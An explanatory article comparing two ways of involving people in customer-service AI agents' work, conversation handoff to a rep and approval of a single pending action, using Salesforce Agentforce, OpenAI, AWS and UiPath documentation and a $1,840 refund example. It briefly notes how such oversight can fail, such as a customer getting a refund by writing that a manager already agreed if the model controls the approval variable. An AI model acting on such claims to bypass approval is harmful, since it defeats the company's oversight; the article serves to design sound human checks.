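# Conversation Handoff to a Human and Approval of a Single AI Agent Action

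## Two ways of bringing a person into an AI agent's work

A customer-service AI agent is software, built on a large language model, that talks with a company's customers by chat, email or phone. Unlike an ordinary chatbot, which only answers, it can also carry out tasks in the company's systems. OpenAI's *A practical guide to building agents* counts a program as an agent when the language model manages the steps of a task and picks the tools for them, which excludes simple chatbots.

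Companies whose AI agents serve customers can bring a person into the agent's work in two ways. A conversation handoff transfers the whole conversation to an employee. An action approval holds one action, such as a refund, until a person approves or rejects it, and then the agent continues. Vendors call both "escalation", so a company can buy one thinking it is the other.

### Conversations and the actions within them

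An action is one operation that an AI agent runs in a system. Agentforce is Salesforce's platform for building AI agents, and in Salesforce's *Legacy Guide* to the older version, an agent uses actions to "get information or perform tasks". In one example, a customer who ordered a red sweater yesterday needs to change the delivery address. The agent would have to take two actions in one short chat, looking up the order and then writing the new address into it.

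On each turn, the older Agentforce software sends the language model the customer's message, the recent history (typically six turns), the developer's instructions and the available actions. The model uses these to choose the next step. If it selects an action, it also fills in the details, such as the order number. Developers call this a tool call because the model is calling separate software.

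A conversation between a customer and an AI agent includes everything the two have written, the questions still open and the customer's mood. The agent may take ten actions during it or none. Those actions have effects that outlast the chat. If the agent refunds the wrong customer, for example, closing the chat window does not bring the money back. A customer can also leave furious when the agent has taken no action. A company that wants a person to step in therefore has to decide whether that person will take over the conversation or approve a single action.

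### The two safeguards defined

In a **conversation handoff**, the AI agent transfers a whole customer interaction, and responsibility for it, to a representative, or rep, who is an employee who serves customers. Many vendors call this employee a "human agent" or "live agent", which can be confused with the software. Lucidya's *Escalating conversations*, a help page for the company's customer-service product, describes the basic sequence. The AI agent steps back, and an automatic message tells the customer that an employee is coming. The conversation then goes to that employee's inbox, or to a tab of unassigned conversations if the company has not set up direct assignment. Agentforce routes conversations through Omni-Channel, the Salesforce system that assigns chats, calls and cases to reps or queues.

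An **action approval** is a person's yes or no to one pending action, meaning an action that the AI agent has proposed, with its details filled in, but has not yet run. The agent carries on after either answer. OpenAI's *Guardrails and human review* gives the example of a support agent with a tool for cancelling orders, which the developer has marked as needing approval. When a customer asks to cancel order 123, the model calls the tool, but the software records an interruption instead of running it and saves the state of the run. Once a person answers yes or no, the same run resumes from that state. If the decision takes a while, the developer can store the state and resume the run later.

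The sample code in that example prints a notice that the cancellation needs approval, then approves it in the next line without asking anyone. This is reasonable for demonstrating the mechanism, and OpenAI allows "a person or policy" to make the decision. But if a developer copied the code unchanged, the pause would not be an action approval as defined above, because no person would make the decision.

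### Six points of difference

| | Conversation handoff | Action approval |
|---|---|---|
| What the person receives | The whole interaction | One operation, with its details filled in |
| What happens to the AI agent | It leaves the conversation | It pauses |
| Who does the work afterwards | The rep | The AI agent |
| Who the person is | A rep | The customer, or an employee acting for the company |
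| What triggers the step | A customer's request, a failure to help, a rule or a supervisor | An attempt to run a particular action, or the model's judgement that it needs a decision |
| When it ends | When the rep closes the conversation or gives it back | When the person decides, or time runs out |

The contrast is less obvious in code than in the table, because a handoff is usually a tool call too. OpenAI lists handing a ticket to a human among the ordinary actions an AI agent can take, alongside sending emails and updating customer records. Salesforce's *Agent Script Reference*, the manual for the language developers use to write Agentforce instructions, has a built-in function called "escalate" that the model can call like any other tool. In the sample script, the function is available only during business hours. A handoff differs from other tool calls, such as a refund, in that the AI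 agent stops talking afterward.

A handoff can remove the AI agent from the conversation or only pause it. UnofficialSF's *Announcing Live AI Agent Monitoring for Supervisors* describes a screen in Salesforce's Spring '25 release where a supervisor can read live chats between AI agents and customers and click "Transfer to Rep". Clicking it removes the AI agent from the conversation and starts the routing to a rep. Ekho's AI agent, which answers buyers' questions about stock, prices and financing, stays in the conversation after a handoff but doesn't reply until a rep switches it back on. This is still a handoff because the rep is now responsible for the next reply to the buyer.

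Who the person is matters more for approvals than for handoffs. A handoff goes to a rep almost by definition, but an approval can come from either the customer or an employee. In customer confirmation, the person chatting with the AI agent approves the action, which shows that the customer wants it but not that the company permits it. In employee approval, the approver acts for the company and did not make the request. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions*, part of the security advice from Amazon's cloud business, recommends a different mechanism for each case. When the application's user is also the approver, the AI agent can show the action's name and details in the chat and wait for a yes or no. When a separate reviewer decides, the request goes to an approval application outside the chat. Both are called human approval, but a company that has only customer confirmation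 has no check on what the customer may receive.

Products that offer a handoff differ in what triggers it. Salesforce's *The Art of the Handoff*, on the telephone version of Agentforce, gives an explicit request for a human as the default trigger. When a buyer asks Ekho's AI agent for a person, the agent first offers to answer the question or book an appointment, and hands over only if the buyer still wants a person. Ekho also hands over buyers who are angry or have lost trust, even if they never ask for a human, a case Salesforce's default trigger doesn't cover. An approval usually has a narrower trigger, which the developer attaches to the action itself. For example, the run pauses whenever the model tries to cancel an order, regardless of the customer's mood.

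An approval ends with one decision, and AWS advises setting a time limit after which the software will normally block the action. A handoff has no natural limit and may take the rep five minutes or several days. In Ekho's system, even replying to the buyer does not close the rep's task, since the buyer may still be waiting for something.

### A refund of $1,840

Suppose a customer tells an online shop's AI agent that one of the two parcels in her order never arrived, and she wants a refund of $1,840. The agent may refund up to $500 on its own. The customer has already explained the problem twice, and her messages are getting angrier.

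With a handoff, the AI agent tells the customer that an employee is taking over, and the system routes the chat to a rep. The rep reads the exchange and takes over the whole request. He can apologise, ask which parcel is missing, check the carrier's records or offer a replacement instead of money. If he decides on a refund, he issues it himself, within any limit the company sets for its reps. The AI agent's $500 limit no longer applies, because the AI agent is no longer handling the request. The transfer changes only who handles the request, so nobody has yet decided whether to refund the $1,840.

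With an approval, the customer stays in the chat with the AI agent. The AI agent prepares a refund of $1,840 for her order, and because the amount is above $500, the software holds it and sends a request to an employee with authority over refunds. The employee approves or rejects the refund, quite possibly without talking to the customer. If the employee approves it, the AI agent issues the refund and tells the customer. If the employee rejects it, the AI agent still has to answer an angry customer, just when she may well most want to talk to a person.

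Asking the customer to confirm would add very little here. It might catch a wrong order number or a mistyped amount, but she has already asked for the money, and her confirmation would not raise the AI agent's limit.

### Two meanings of "escalation"

In customer service, to escalate usually means to pass a customer on to someone else, and Salesforce uses the word that way. *Create a Sample Outbound Flow for Agentforce Service Agents* describes a routing set-up that "escalates a conversation from an AI agent to a rep". The "escalate" function in Agent Script does the same job, and it requires an active connection to Omni-Channel so that the conversation has somewhere to go.

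UiPath comes from a different field, office process automation, and uses the word "escalation" differently. According to UiPath's *Escalations*, the purpose is to "route decisions to a human for validation, approval, or manual assistance". The developer builds a form, decides who receives it (such as a named user or the group member with the fewest tasks waiting) and specifies which details the AI agent fills in. The tutorial in UiPath's *Creating agent escalations with Action apps* uses a form with two buttons, Approve and Deny. The AI agent runs a web search, sends the result to the assigned person and stays suspended until that person responds. For each possible answer, the developer chooses whether the AI agent continues or ends its run. No step in this sequence puts the assigned person in touch with a customer, even if the run ends.

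The same holds for UiPath's conversational AI agents. When UiPath introduced them as a public preview, it explained that an escalation assigns a task to another user and blocks the conversation until that user completes it. The customer has no one to talk to in the meantime, whereas an escalation in Salesforce's sense gives the customer someone new to talk to.

UiPath's escalation is also somewhat broader than action approval. In one of UiPath's examples, an AI agent finds several customers with the same name and needs help telling them apart. The person who helps supplies a fact and has no pending action to allow or refuse. The closest match to the definition above is an instruction that UiPath suggests developers give the AI agent, which tells it to escalate before using a certain tool and to include the details of the proposed action.

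A brochure that says a product "supports human escalation" can mislead a buyer even if it is true, because vendors use the term differently. UiPath's *Action Center release notes* (2026) are only a little less vague. They say "Agents can escalate to humans", then mention an "Action Center" and "escalation apps", which helps only a reader who already knows what those are. Suppose the buyer runs the online shop and worries about angry customers. If the product follows UiPath's usage, the customer with the missing parcel waits while someone she never meets looks at a form. If the buyer worries instead about large refunds and the product follows Salesforce's usage, customers can reach a rep, but a refund of $1,840 might still go through without anyone's approval.

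Knowing the vendor does not always settle what "escalation" means. Microsoft uses the word in Salesforce's sense in Copilot Studio, its tool for building AI agents, where reports count a conversation that reaches the transfer step as an "Escalated" session. But Microsoft also lists "escalating complex customer support cases" and explicit approval among the uses of a different Copilot Studio feature, which sends a colleague a request for information. A third function, which Microsoft (2026) listed as still in development in September, pauses chosen tool calls until a person approves or denies them, and its summary does not use the word "escalation". Ekho applies the term both to its handoff and to a mode in which the AI agent asks the staff a question while it keeps talking to the buyer. In AWS's usage, escalation paths send an unanswered approval request to a second reviewer or to management.

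OpenAI's advice shows how easily the two safeguards can be conflated. Under one heading on human intervention, OpenAI recommends bringing in a person when the AI agent has repeatedly failed to understand the customer, and also when the agent is about to do something risky, such as cancelling an order or authorising a large refund. Repeated failure calls for someone to take over the conversation. For the risky action, OpenAI recommends only "human oversight", which could mean either taking over the conversation or approving that one action.

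Whatever terms a vendor uses, a buyer can identify a handoff by asking about a specific refund request: who writes the next message to the customer, and who issues the refund? In a handoff, the rep does both. If the AI agent does both, the product offers an approval or some form of advice, and the buyer still has to ask whether anyone at the company can reject the refund before it is issued.

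## Handing a whole conversation to an employee

After a customer asks for a person, an Agentforce chat passes through the AI agent, a routing program the company set up, a queue and the rep's screen before the rep sends a first message. The transfer can stall at any of these points. Suppose the customer with the missing parcel writes at 3 p.m. on a weekday that she wants to talk to a person.

What happens next depends on when the shop built its AI agent. *Migrate Legacy Agents to the New Agentforce Builder* (Shrivastava, 2026) explains that since the week of 13 July 2026, companies can create new AI agents only in the new builder, which uses Agent Script. Agents from the older builder keep working, and companies can still edit them. The shop in this example uses the new builder.

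### From the request to the rep's first message

In Agent Script, a developer divides the AI agent's work into subagents, each with its own instructions and actions. (Salesforce called them topics until April 2026, and the old name still appears in some of its documentation.) A router reads the customer's message and picks a subagent. In the sample router in Salesforce's *Agent Script Blocks*, the choices are an identity check, orders, common questions and escalation to a rep. The router can choose escalation only during the company's business hours and only if the customer has proved their identity.

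In the sample, until a customer proves her identity, the router can only send her to the identity check, so a customer who can't pass it can't reach a rep. A company that copied the sample would shut out some of the people who most need a human, although the developer could fix this by deleting one condition.

A developer can also give the escalate function directly to any subagent instead of creating a separate escalation subagent. In Salesforce's sample, an instruction tells the model to call the function if the user wants to speak with a human. An "available when" condition hides the function outside business hours, so the model can't call it then, even if the customer insists. During business hours, the model still decides whether to call it. The condition reads a variable rather than a clock, so the developer has to make sure the variable is set correctly, including on public holidays.

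To find an employee, the script needs a connection block for messaging as well as the function call. The block holds the text the customer will see, the type of route and the name of an outbound Omni-Channel flow. A flow is an automated sequence of steps that an administrator assembles on screen. The outbound flow determines where a chat goes when it leaves the AI agent.

The AI agent sends the customer a message before it attempts the transfer. In the sample script, the AI agent promises to "connect you to the next available service representative". In an implementation guide from Salesforce (2025), written for the older builder, it says only that it will check whether any reps are available. The second wording is safer because nobody knows yet whether the transfer will work.

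The same guide includes an example outbound flow for Makana, a fictional maker of medical devices. The flow first counts the reps who are online for the messaging queue. If at least one is online, a step called Route Work sends the chat and its history to the queue; otherwise, the chat stays with the AI agent. Agent Script points to the same type of flow, so developers can use this design in the new builder too.

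A flow can send the chat to a queue, to a particular rep, or to another AI agent. Choosing a particular rep suits a customer who already deals with someone. Vonage, which sells contact-centre software that works with Agentforce, describes a set-up where a second AI agent takes the calls that the first could not resolve. In Salesforce's vocabulary, a company can call this an escalation, but it isn't a conversation handoff because no employee is involved. A buyer who wants a handoff has to ask where the flow sends the chat.

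Our customer's flow leads to the queue, and Omni-Channel assigns the chat to a rep. In the Makana example, each chat takes up 25 per cent of a rep's capacity, so one rep can handle four at a time, and a new chat goes to the rep with the least open work. Reps set their status to Available or Busy to show whether they can take chats. The request appears in a sidebar on the chosen rep's screen. He accepts it, opens the session record, which shows some of what has happened so far, and writes to the customer.

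By then the AI agent has left the chat. It evidently leaves only after the flow finds somewhere to send the customer, because in the Makana example it keeps talking to her when no rep is online.

Some companies use another supplier's contact-centre system to route their chats. Salesforce's *Support Agentforce Service Agents* lists what that system has to do, which also shows the steps that Omni-Channel normally carries out unseen:

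1. Salesforce sends the supplier's system a routing request with the ID of the outbound flow.
2. The supplier's system asks Salesforce to run the flow, or sends the chat to a fallback queue if that fails.
3. The flow returns the ID of a rep or a queue.
4. The supplier's system creates a work record for that rep or queue.
5. It reports to Salesforce whether the routing succeeded.

The last step is easy to overlook. Salesforce's earlier chatbots, Einstein Bots, needed a similar report. According to Salesforce's *Transfer the Bot Session to Another Target*, the bot only supplied a list of possible destinations. The business using the bot needed its own software to make the transfer and then report to the bot whether it had worked. With either product, a programming mistake at this point could leave Salesforce with incorrect information about who is handling the conversation.

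### Default and dynamic escalation in the older builder

If the shop built its AI agent before July 2026, the customer's request may be handled differently. The older software sorts each message into a topic. For telephone calls, Salesforce says a request for a human goes to the Escalation topic, and a hidden action immediately starts the outbound flow. This process, called default escalation, bypasses any instructions the developer has written in the topic, so the AI agent can't ask for an order number or look anything up first. Vonage warns that the AI agent can't escalate a call unless the shop has assigned it the Escalation topic.

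Salesforce presents the bypass as a limitation, and it is one for the company, since the rep may have to begin by asking who is calling. But a customer who has already explained her problem twice may want to be transferred as soon as she asks.

It isn't clear that the bypass applies to chats as well as calls. In the Makana guide, the developer adds an instruction to the Escalation topic that tells the AI agent to ask for an email address if it doesn't have one. The instructions for outside suppliers also use the Escalation topic, to make the AI agent summarise why the customer wants a person and save the reason where the rep can read it. Neither instruction would be much use if the transfer always happened before the AI agent reached it. The bypass may depend on the channel, so a company that relies on such an instruction should test it on each channel it uses.

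Dynamic escalation lets the developer control what happens before the transfer. The developer first sets the canEscalate field on the topic's record to true, which marks the topic as eligible for escalation to a rep. The field is false by default, according to Salesforce's *GenAiPluginDefinition*. The developer then writes instructions that include the word "Escalation" in quotation marks, because the software recognises the action by that name.

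Salesforce offers two patterns for handing a conversation to a rep. In one, the AI agent may escalate only if the caller has given an email address, and otherwise must ask for it. In the other, it may escalate only after it has opened a case, which is Salesforce's record of a customer's problem. Either way, the rep starts with information he would otherwise have to collect.

The drawback for the customer is that she has to do something before she can talk to an employee. The sample instruction about the email address makes no exception for a caller who refuses to give one or doesn't have one. Salesforce describes the AI agent in this role as a "gatekeeper" and lists fewer transfers among the benefits. It gives no figures, and a fall in transfers would be hard to interpret because it would include callers who hung up as well as those who got their answer from the AI agent.

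These patterns are also only instructions to a language model, which may not apply them as the developer meant. For example, Orbe reported on Salesforce's user forum that saying "escalate" produced a transfer, but answering "yes" to an offer of one did not.

In a third design, which Salesforce calls smart routing, the AI agent finds out what the caller wants and routes the call to a person, without trying to solve the problem itself. The agent has a single Escalation topic, whose description covers every request, and one instruction, which is to pass the call to a person. This design may suit a company that wants a better telephone menu but isn't ready to let software handle refunds.

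### Which settings still apply in the new builder

Salesforce's *GenAiPlugin*, a reference page for a release that was in preview, still lists the canEscalate field among the properties of a topic. But Salesforce's list of Agent Script keywords does not include it, and developers working in Agent Script use the escalate function and "available when" instead.

A developer can reproduce both patterns from the telephone article by making the function available only when a particular variable has a value. To require an email address, the developer uses the variable for the address. To require a case, the developer has the case-opening action store the case number in a variable, and uses that variable.

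| | Older builder | New builder |
|---|---|---|
| What a request for a person leads to | The Escalation topic | An escalation subagent, or a direct call to the escalate function |
| How to require an email address or a case first | canEscalate and a written instruction | An "available when" condition |
| Where the company sets the message and the outbound flow | The AI agent's connection settings | The connection block in the script |
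| What manages the queue | Omni-Channel | Omni-Channel |

The change in the second row is the important one because a condition leaves the model with no function to call, whereas the model can still escalate too early under an instruction. Salesforce's *Enhance Your Agents in the New Agentforce Builder* says that AI agents will follow business rules "every time, not just most of the time". That claim is reasonable for a condition that blocks a transfer, but too strong for the sample script above, in which the model still decides whether the customer has asked for a person.

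Upgrading an older AI agent creates a copy with its subagents, actions, messages, settings and connections converted to Agent Script. Shrivastava warns that the upgrade changes how the AI agent routes and plans, even where the business rules are unchanged, and advises running the same tests on both versions. His tests check whether a given message leads to the expected subagent and the expected actions in the right order. They should include requests for a person, phrased in several ways. The old version stays active during testing and is switched off automatically when the company activates the new one.

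### How Omni-Channel ranks the queue

It is now a minute or so past three, and our customer is in the queue with other people. Omni-Channel compares the waiting items in a fixed order, which UnofficialSF's *Standard Omni-Channel End of Life* sets out:

1. Primary priority, where the lowest number goes first.
2. Secondary priority, again with the lowest number first. This is optional.
3. Acceptance due date, where the earliest goes first. This is also optional.
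4. Time in the queue, where the oldest item goes first.

Each criterion applies only when chats tie on all the ones above it. If every chat has the same priorities and no due date, as in a simple set-up like Makana's, customers are served in order of arrival.

The acceptance due date is the newest of the four. It arrived with Salesforce's Winter '26 release and works only in Enhanced Omni-Channel, to which Salesforce planned to move almost all remaining customers by June 2026. It addresses a weakness of fixed priorities. Suppose a company promises some customers an answer within two hours and gives them priority 2, and promises others an answer within eight hours and gives them priority 5. A customer in the second group who has waited seven hours has one hour left, but a new request from the first group, with two hours left, still goes first because its priority number is lower.

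With due dates, the outbound flow calculates a deadline for each chat, and Omni-Channel takes the chat with the earliest deadline first. Suppose the shop promises ordinary customers a rep within ten minutes and premium customers one within two. Our customer joined at 3:01, so her deadline is 3:11. A premium customer who joins at 3:08 has a deadline of 3:10 and goes ahead of her. One who joins at 3:10 has a deadline of 3:12 and waits behind her. Under fixed priorities, every premium customer who arrived while she was waiting would have gone ahead of her.

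This works only if the chats have the same primary and secondary priority, since Omni-Channel sorts by those first. UnofficialSF suggests a primary priority of 5 for all ordinary work, so that a supervisor can move an emergency to the front by changing its priority to 1 or 2. The Makana guide sets its routing priority to 1, the highest, so a supervisor can't give an emergency a higher one. That is harmless in a demonstration with one queue, but a company would do better to change it before adopting due dates.

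The deadline affects only the order of the queue. If it passes, the customer stays near the front, but no rep becomes free any sooner. A company that promises customers an answer within ten minutes can compare the deadlines with the times reps accepted the chats to see how often it kept that promise.

### When no rep is free

The Makana flow's condition counts only how many reps are online, so the flow treats having no reps online differently from having online reps who are all busy.

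If no employee is online, the flow does not route the chat. The AI agent keeps the conversation, including everything the customer has told it, and follows its instructions for a failed transfer. Makana's instructions are to acknowledge the problem and offer to open a case. If the customer agrees, the AI agent opens one and gives her the case number, subject and description. If it can't open the case, it must tell her.

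In the older builder, the AI agent attempts escalation only once per session. A customer who asks for a person at 8:55, before the first rep has logged on, would apparently have to start a new chat to try again at 9:05. The reference for the escalate function in Agent Script doesn't list this limit, so a company that changes builders should find out what happens after a second request.

If one rep is online and already has four chats, the condition is still met and the customer joins the queue. The step that counts the reps can also return the number of waiting items, which Makana's flow requests but doesn't use in the decision. A developer could add a second condition so that the AI agent keeps the chat and offers to open a case when the queue is long.

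Once a chat is in the queue, it can stay there indefinitely. UnofficialSF mentions causes such as a fire alarm, an emergency meeting or a shift that ended with chats still waiting. To deal with this, it describes a second flow that starts when a session's status becomes Waiting and acts after a set time, such as 10 or 20 minutes. The flow can move the chat to another queue, a bot or an Agentforce AI agent. A company can also store a separate time limit on each session, so that some customers wait longer than others before being moved.

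When UnofficialSF wrote its advice, Salesforce's flows had no action for closing a session. UnofficialSF's workaround is to transfer the overdue chat to a small "janitor" bot, which apologises that the team is unavailable, suggests trying again later or visiting the help centre, and ends the chat.

UnofficialSF recommends this partly because it keeps a few very long waits from distorting the company's reports. But those customers did wait, and they left without help. If the shop cuts off every wait at 20 minutes, its average waiting time will fall even if no one answers any faster. The shop would also need to count the chats that the bot closed.

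For the customer with the missing parcel, a closed chat would be worse than a long wait. She would have explained her problem to the AI agent, waited in a queue for 20 minutes and received an apology, but no employee would have her claim on a to-do list. Opening a case before the transfer prevents this because the case remains after the chat closes. This is the benefit of the case-first pattern, even though it looks like an obstacle when reps are free. Sending overdue chats to an AI agent that can open a case would have much the same effect.

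Salesforce checks every minute for timed steps that are due, but on a busy system a step may run up to five minutes late. A chat meant for a bot will not move if the fallback queue is the one it is already in. Rerouting also sometimes fails for other reasons, and UnofficialSF recommends a second timed step to catch the chats that the first one missed.

### Completed and unfinished actions

A handoff does not reverse anything the AI agent has done. The steps in the outbound flow check whether reps are available and route the chat, and they don't change orders, payments or addresses. Salesforce's case-first pattern, in which a case is created before the transfer, depends on this because the rep needs the case afterward.

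Transferring a conversation to an employee does not stop a refund the AI agent has already issued, so the shop can overpay. For example, the AI agent may have refunded $500, its limit, before the customer asks for a person. If the rep then agrees that she deserves her $1,840 and refunds the full amount, the shop will have paid her $2,340. If the AI agent has only promised a refund, no money has been paid yet, and the rep has to decide whether to keep the promise.

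Salesforce's reference for the escalate function gives no rule for an action that is still running when the transfer begins. The nearest rule on the same page covers moves between subagents. A developer can order such a move as soon as an action finishes, but it may not happen until all the actions have run. If escalation worked the same way, which Salesforce doesn't state, the AI agent would finish all its actions before the transfer.

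The problem probably won't arise in most chats. In the older software, the model chooses an action, receives the result and then chooses the next step, so an earlier action has normally finished by the time the model escalates. The danger is greater when something other than the model starts the transfer, as when a supervisor clicks the transfer button while a refund is running. Some actions also only start a process elsewhere. A refund action may report success once it has sent the request to a payment company, hours before the money moves.

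Until a company has tested whether a transfer stops an action in progress, it is safer to assume the action will finish. The rep should check the order or payment record before repeating anything, even if the chat contains no confirmation. A developer can test this fairly easily by building a harmless action that takes 30 seconds, forcing a transfer halfway through, and checking what the system recorded.

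### Whether the AI agent can take the conversation back

If the transfer fails because no rep is online, the AI agent continues the conversation. If the customer is waiting in the queue, a timed flow can send her back to an AI agent. Once a rep has accepted the chat, it can return to automation only if someone routes it there again. In Ekho, the rep only has to switch the AI agent back on.

Salesforce's *Transfer Messaging Sessions with Omni-Channel Flows* describes how a rep can start such a transfer at companies that use another supplier's routing. The rep picks a flow from a list of destinations, and the flow can lead to a queue, another rep or a bot. If the supplier's system doesn't process the request within 60 seconds, Salesforce treats the transfer as failed and prompts the rep to try again. For systems that can't finish in time, Salesforce recommends reporting success first and creating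 the work record afterwards. A transfer can therefore count as successful before any person or bot has the chat.

Salesforce says that the AI agent keeps the context of the conversation when an escalation fails. Its instructions for transfers that a rep starts cover only routing, not what a bot receiving the chat would know about the rep's part of it. An AI agent that takes over without knowing that the rep has agreed to send a replacement parcel could offer the customer a refund as well.

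## Approving a single pending action

When an action needs approval, the software saves the model's call and resumes the run once a person has answered, as in OpenAI's example of the cancelled order. The model then receives either the result of the call or a message that the person refused it. Some products also let the person edit the call, for example by reducing a refund from $1,840 to $920.

After a person approves the action, the software should run the call it saved. If the model wrote the call again, it could fill in a different amount, and the refund issued would then not be the one the person approved.

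### Two methods in Amazon Bedrock Agents

Amazon Bedrock Agents, AWS's service for building AI agents, has two built-in ways to pause an action. AWS's *Implement human-in-the-loop confirmation with Amazon Bedrock Agents* demonstrates both with an assistant that books time off for employees. The assistant looks up an employee's remaining days immediately because this changes nothing, but the developer can require approval before it books, changes or cancels leave, since those actions alter a database.

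The simpler method is user confirmation. AWS's *Get user confirmation before invoking action group function* sets out the messages that pass between Bedrock and the application, meaning the company's own software that displays the chat:

1. The application sends the employee's message to Bedrock.
2. The model chooses the booking function. Bedrock returns the function's name and values to the application, with an ID for this particular call.
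3. The application shows them to the employee, with buttons to confirm or reject.
4. The application sends Bedrock a second request, which contains the answer CONFIRM or DENY.
5. After CONFIRM the AI agent runs the function, and after DENY it doesn't.

In the second method, return of control, the AI agent passes the call to the application instead of running it. The application can check the values, change them, show them to someone, reject the call or carry it out. In AWS's example, the employee sees a form with the number of days and the start date, notices that the leave would begin on a Sunday and corrects the date. The application then books the leave and reports the result to the AI agent.

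If a user edits an action after the AI agent has checked it, the system that carries out the action has to check the new values. In AWS's example, the AI agent accepts an employee's request for three days off because the balance is five. If the employee then changes the three to 100 in the form, the AI agent doesn't check again, so the application's booking system has to reject the request. The online shop would have the same problem if customers could edit refunds. The AI agent might accept a refund of $184 and the customer could change it to $1,840, so the payment system would have to enforce the $500 limit itself.

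A developer switches on user confirmation for individual actions, whereas return of control covers every action in a group. AWS's example puts the leave requests in a separate group from the look-ups. Otherwise, the application would have to carry out the harmless look-ups too.

In both methods, the application controls who sees the question. A developer could show it to a manager instead of the user, but the application would then have to find the manager, wait for an answer and handle the case where none came.

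### Waiting for an approver outside the chat

A separate reviewer, such as an employee who approves refunds, may be away when a request arrives. For such reviewers, AWS recommends Step Functions, its service for running multi-step processes. The process issues a token that identifies the current step, then pauses. An approval application shows the reviewer the request and returns the token with a success or a failure. The reviewer uses only this application, which holds the credentials and should record who decided and when.

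Long waits break systems that treat an approval like any other tool call. When an AI agent in Copilot Studio starts an automated flow, the call fails if the flow doesn't respond within 100 seconds. Microsoft notes that a manager might approve in two minutes or two days, and both exceed that limit. AWS's runtime for AI agents ends a session after 15 minutes if the program stops responding to health checks while it waits for a reviewer.

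Cloudflare, which hosts AI agents for developers, offers separate methods for approvals that take minutes and approvals that take months. A company can find out which kind its own system can handle by leaving a test request unanswered overnight and approving it in the morning.

### What a customer's confirmation establishes

Agentforce also has a built-in confirmation step. In Agent Script, the developer sets an action's require_user_confirmation property, which Salesforce defines as whether "the customer must confirm before the agent runs the action". In the builder, the same option is a switch labelled "Require user confirmation". Salesforce's *Secure Your Agentforce Custom Actions* tells developers to use it for every custom action that changes a company's data or sends emails on the user's behalf.

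A shop manager who sees that switch on the refund action might conclude that someone checks the refunds. Suppose the shop refunds a missing parcel only after the carrier has searched for it for ten days, and our customer asks on the third day. The AI agent asks whether she wants $1,840 back for this order, and she naturally says yes. Her answer confirms that the AI agent understood her, but she can't waive the ten-day search on the shop's behalf and has probably never heard of it.

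An employee who knows the policy would reject the refund, or make an exception and take responsibility for it. But he may not know that the customer would rather have a replacement parcel than the money. Customer confirmation is good at catching this kind of misunderstanding. Workato's *User confirmation* recommends it against "parameter hallucination", where the model fills in a plausible but wrong value, such as the number of a different order.

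Salesforce's *Exercise 3*, a tutorial on managing support cases, warns that confirmation stops the AI agent from acting without approval but "doesn't stop it from doing the wrong thing", such as escalating a case it has already escalated. The tutorial adds a variable that records the first escalation and an instruction not to repeat it. A refund action needs a similar record, because a customer who is asked twice to confirm the same refund may well approve it both times.

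The customer's confirmation doesn't come with permissions that can limit the action either. An Agentforce agent that serves employees runs an action under the identity of the employee who asked, so that employee's permissions can limit it. An agent that serves customers runs the action under its own identity. Salesforce therefore requires developers to verify the customer, for example with a one-time password sent by email, and to limit the action to data that belongs to her. These measures keep her from accessing other people's orders, but they don't establish whether her own order qualifies for a refund.

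In the tutorial on support cases, the "user" is an account manager, so an employee gives the confirmation. But she is confirming her own request, so this isn't employee approval in the sense used here. Oracle's users have met the same ambiguity. *Human-in-the-Loop Feature for AI Agent Approvals*, a post on Oracle's customer forum, explains that the "human-in-the-loop" option for an AI agent's tools adds a self-approval step that does not involve other users.

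### Confirmation in Agentforce Coworker

Agentforce Coworker is an assistant that employees open from Salesforce's search bar. They can type a command to create or change records. According to Salesforce's *Search or Create and Modify Records with Agentforce Coworker*, the assistant then shows the proposed changes, with the old and new values for an update. The employee must confirm the changes, and can refine a new record before doing so.

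Coworker checks whether the employee has permission to make a change only after confirmation. If the employee lacks permission, the change fails, according to Salesforce's *Give Users Access to Create and Update Records with Agentforce Coworker*. This order keeps the data safe but can waste the employee's time, because a proposed change can appear on the screen even if the employee isn't allowed to make it.

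One command can create or update up to 15 records. Suppose a sales manager tells Coworker to move 15 deals to a new owner. Salesforce doesn't say whether she has to confirm each record separately, or what happens if she has permission to edit only 12 of them. An administrator can check both with test records before switching on the feature. If one click approves all 15 changes, the manager has to read 15 pairs of values to know what she is agreeing to.

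Coworker's permission check does more than a customer's confirmation can because it applies limits set by the company. But only the requester looks at the change, so if the manager has permission to reassign the deals, she can still do it by mistake.

### Building an employee's sign-off in Agentforce

Salesforce lists eight properties for an action in Agent Script, and none of them sends the action to an employee. A company that wants employee approval has to build it, which it can do in a flow or a subagent.

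With a flow, the developer gives the AI agent an action that only requests a refund. The action starts a flow that records the order, the amount and the reason, and notifies an employee who has authority over refunds. If the employee approves, a second flow pays the refund. The AI agent has no action that pays refunds above $500, so nothing the customer writes can make it issue one. The drawbacks are that no paused run resumes and that the developer has to arrange for someone, or another automatic message, to tell the customer the result.

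With a subagent, the AI agent can issue the refund itself after the approval. In a sample from Salesforce's reference, the script checks a variable called approval_required and, if it is true, moves to a subagent named approval_workflow. Neither the move nor the subagent's name brings in a person, so the developer still has to write the steps that contact an employee and collect the decision.

These moves, which Salesforce calls transitions, go one way. The script leaves the refund subagent immediately and skips any instructions after the transition. When the approval subagent finishes, control doesn't return to the refund subagent unless the developer has written a second transition. Even then, the refund subagent starts from the beginning. There is no saved call to resume, so the developer has to recreate the pause with variables.

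The script must therefore store the order number and the amount before it leaves the refund subagent. It also needs a variable for the state of the request, such as pending, approved or rejected. Without one, the refund subagent would start over, find that the amount still requires approval and send the customer through the same steps again.

The model could also change the amount after it is approved. Agentforce lets the model fill in an action's input only if the input is required and the developer hasn't assigned it a value. The developer can therefore prevent the change by assigning the input the approved amount from the stored variable.

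An "available when" condition can hide the refund action until the employee approves it. In Salesforce's bank transfer example, the transfer action stays hidden until the script has checked the account details and the limit. Salesforce warns developers never to let the model set the variable that reveals the action. For the refund, the variable should come from the employee's recorded decision. If the model could set it, a customer might get her refund by writing that a manager had already agreed.

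The developer also has to hide the action again afterwards, because Agentforce does not do this automatically. If the action stays visible to the model, the model may call it repeatedly, which for this customer would mean a second $1,840.

Timing is also a problem, because Agentforce runs a subagent only when the conversation first enters it, after each action and whenever the customer writes. An approval given while the customer is silent doesn't start a run. The developer can add a step that looks up the decision at the start of each run, so that the AI agent finds it when the customer next writes. That step shouldn't issue the payment, because it can run several times after one message. If the customer has closed the chat, the refund may never go out. For approvals that take more than a few minutes, the design with two flows is probably better.

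### Employee approvals that Salesforce added in 2026

Salesforce did add ready-made employee approvals in 2026, but for other kinds of work. *Sales Cloud* (Marshall, 2026) describes one in the Winter '27 release for Agentforce Engagement, an AI agent that writes to potential buyers. A sales team can review every email before it goes out, review only the first one to each person, or use a flow to pick the emails that need approval. This lets employees approve a pending action, but only when that action is sending a sales email.

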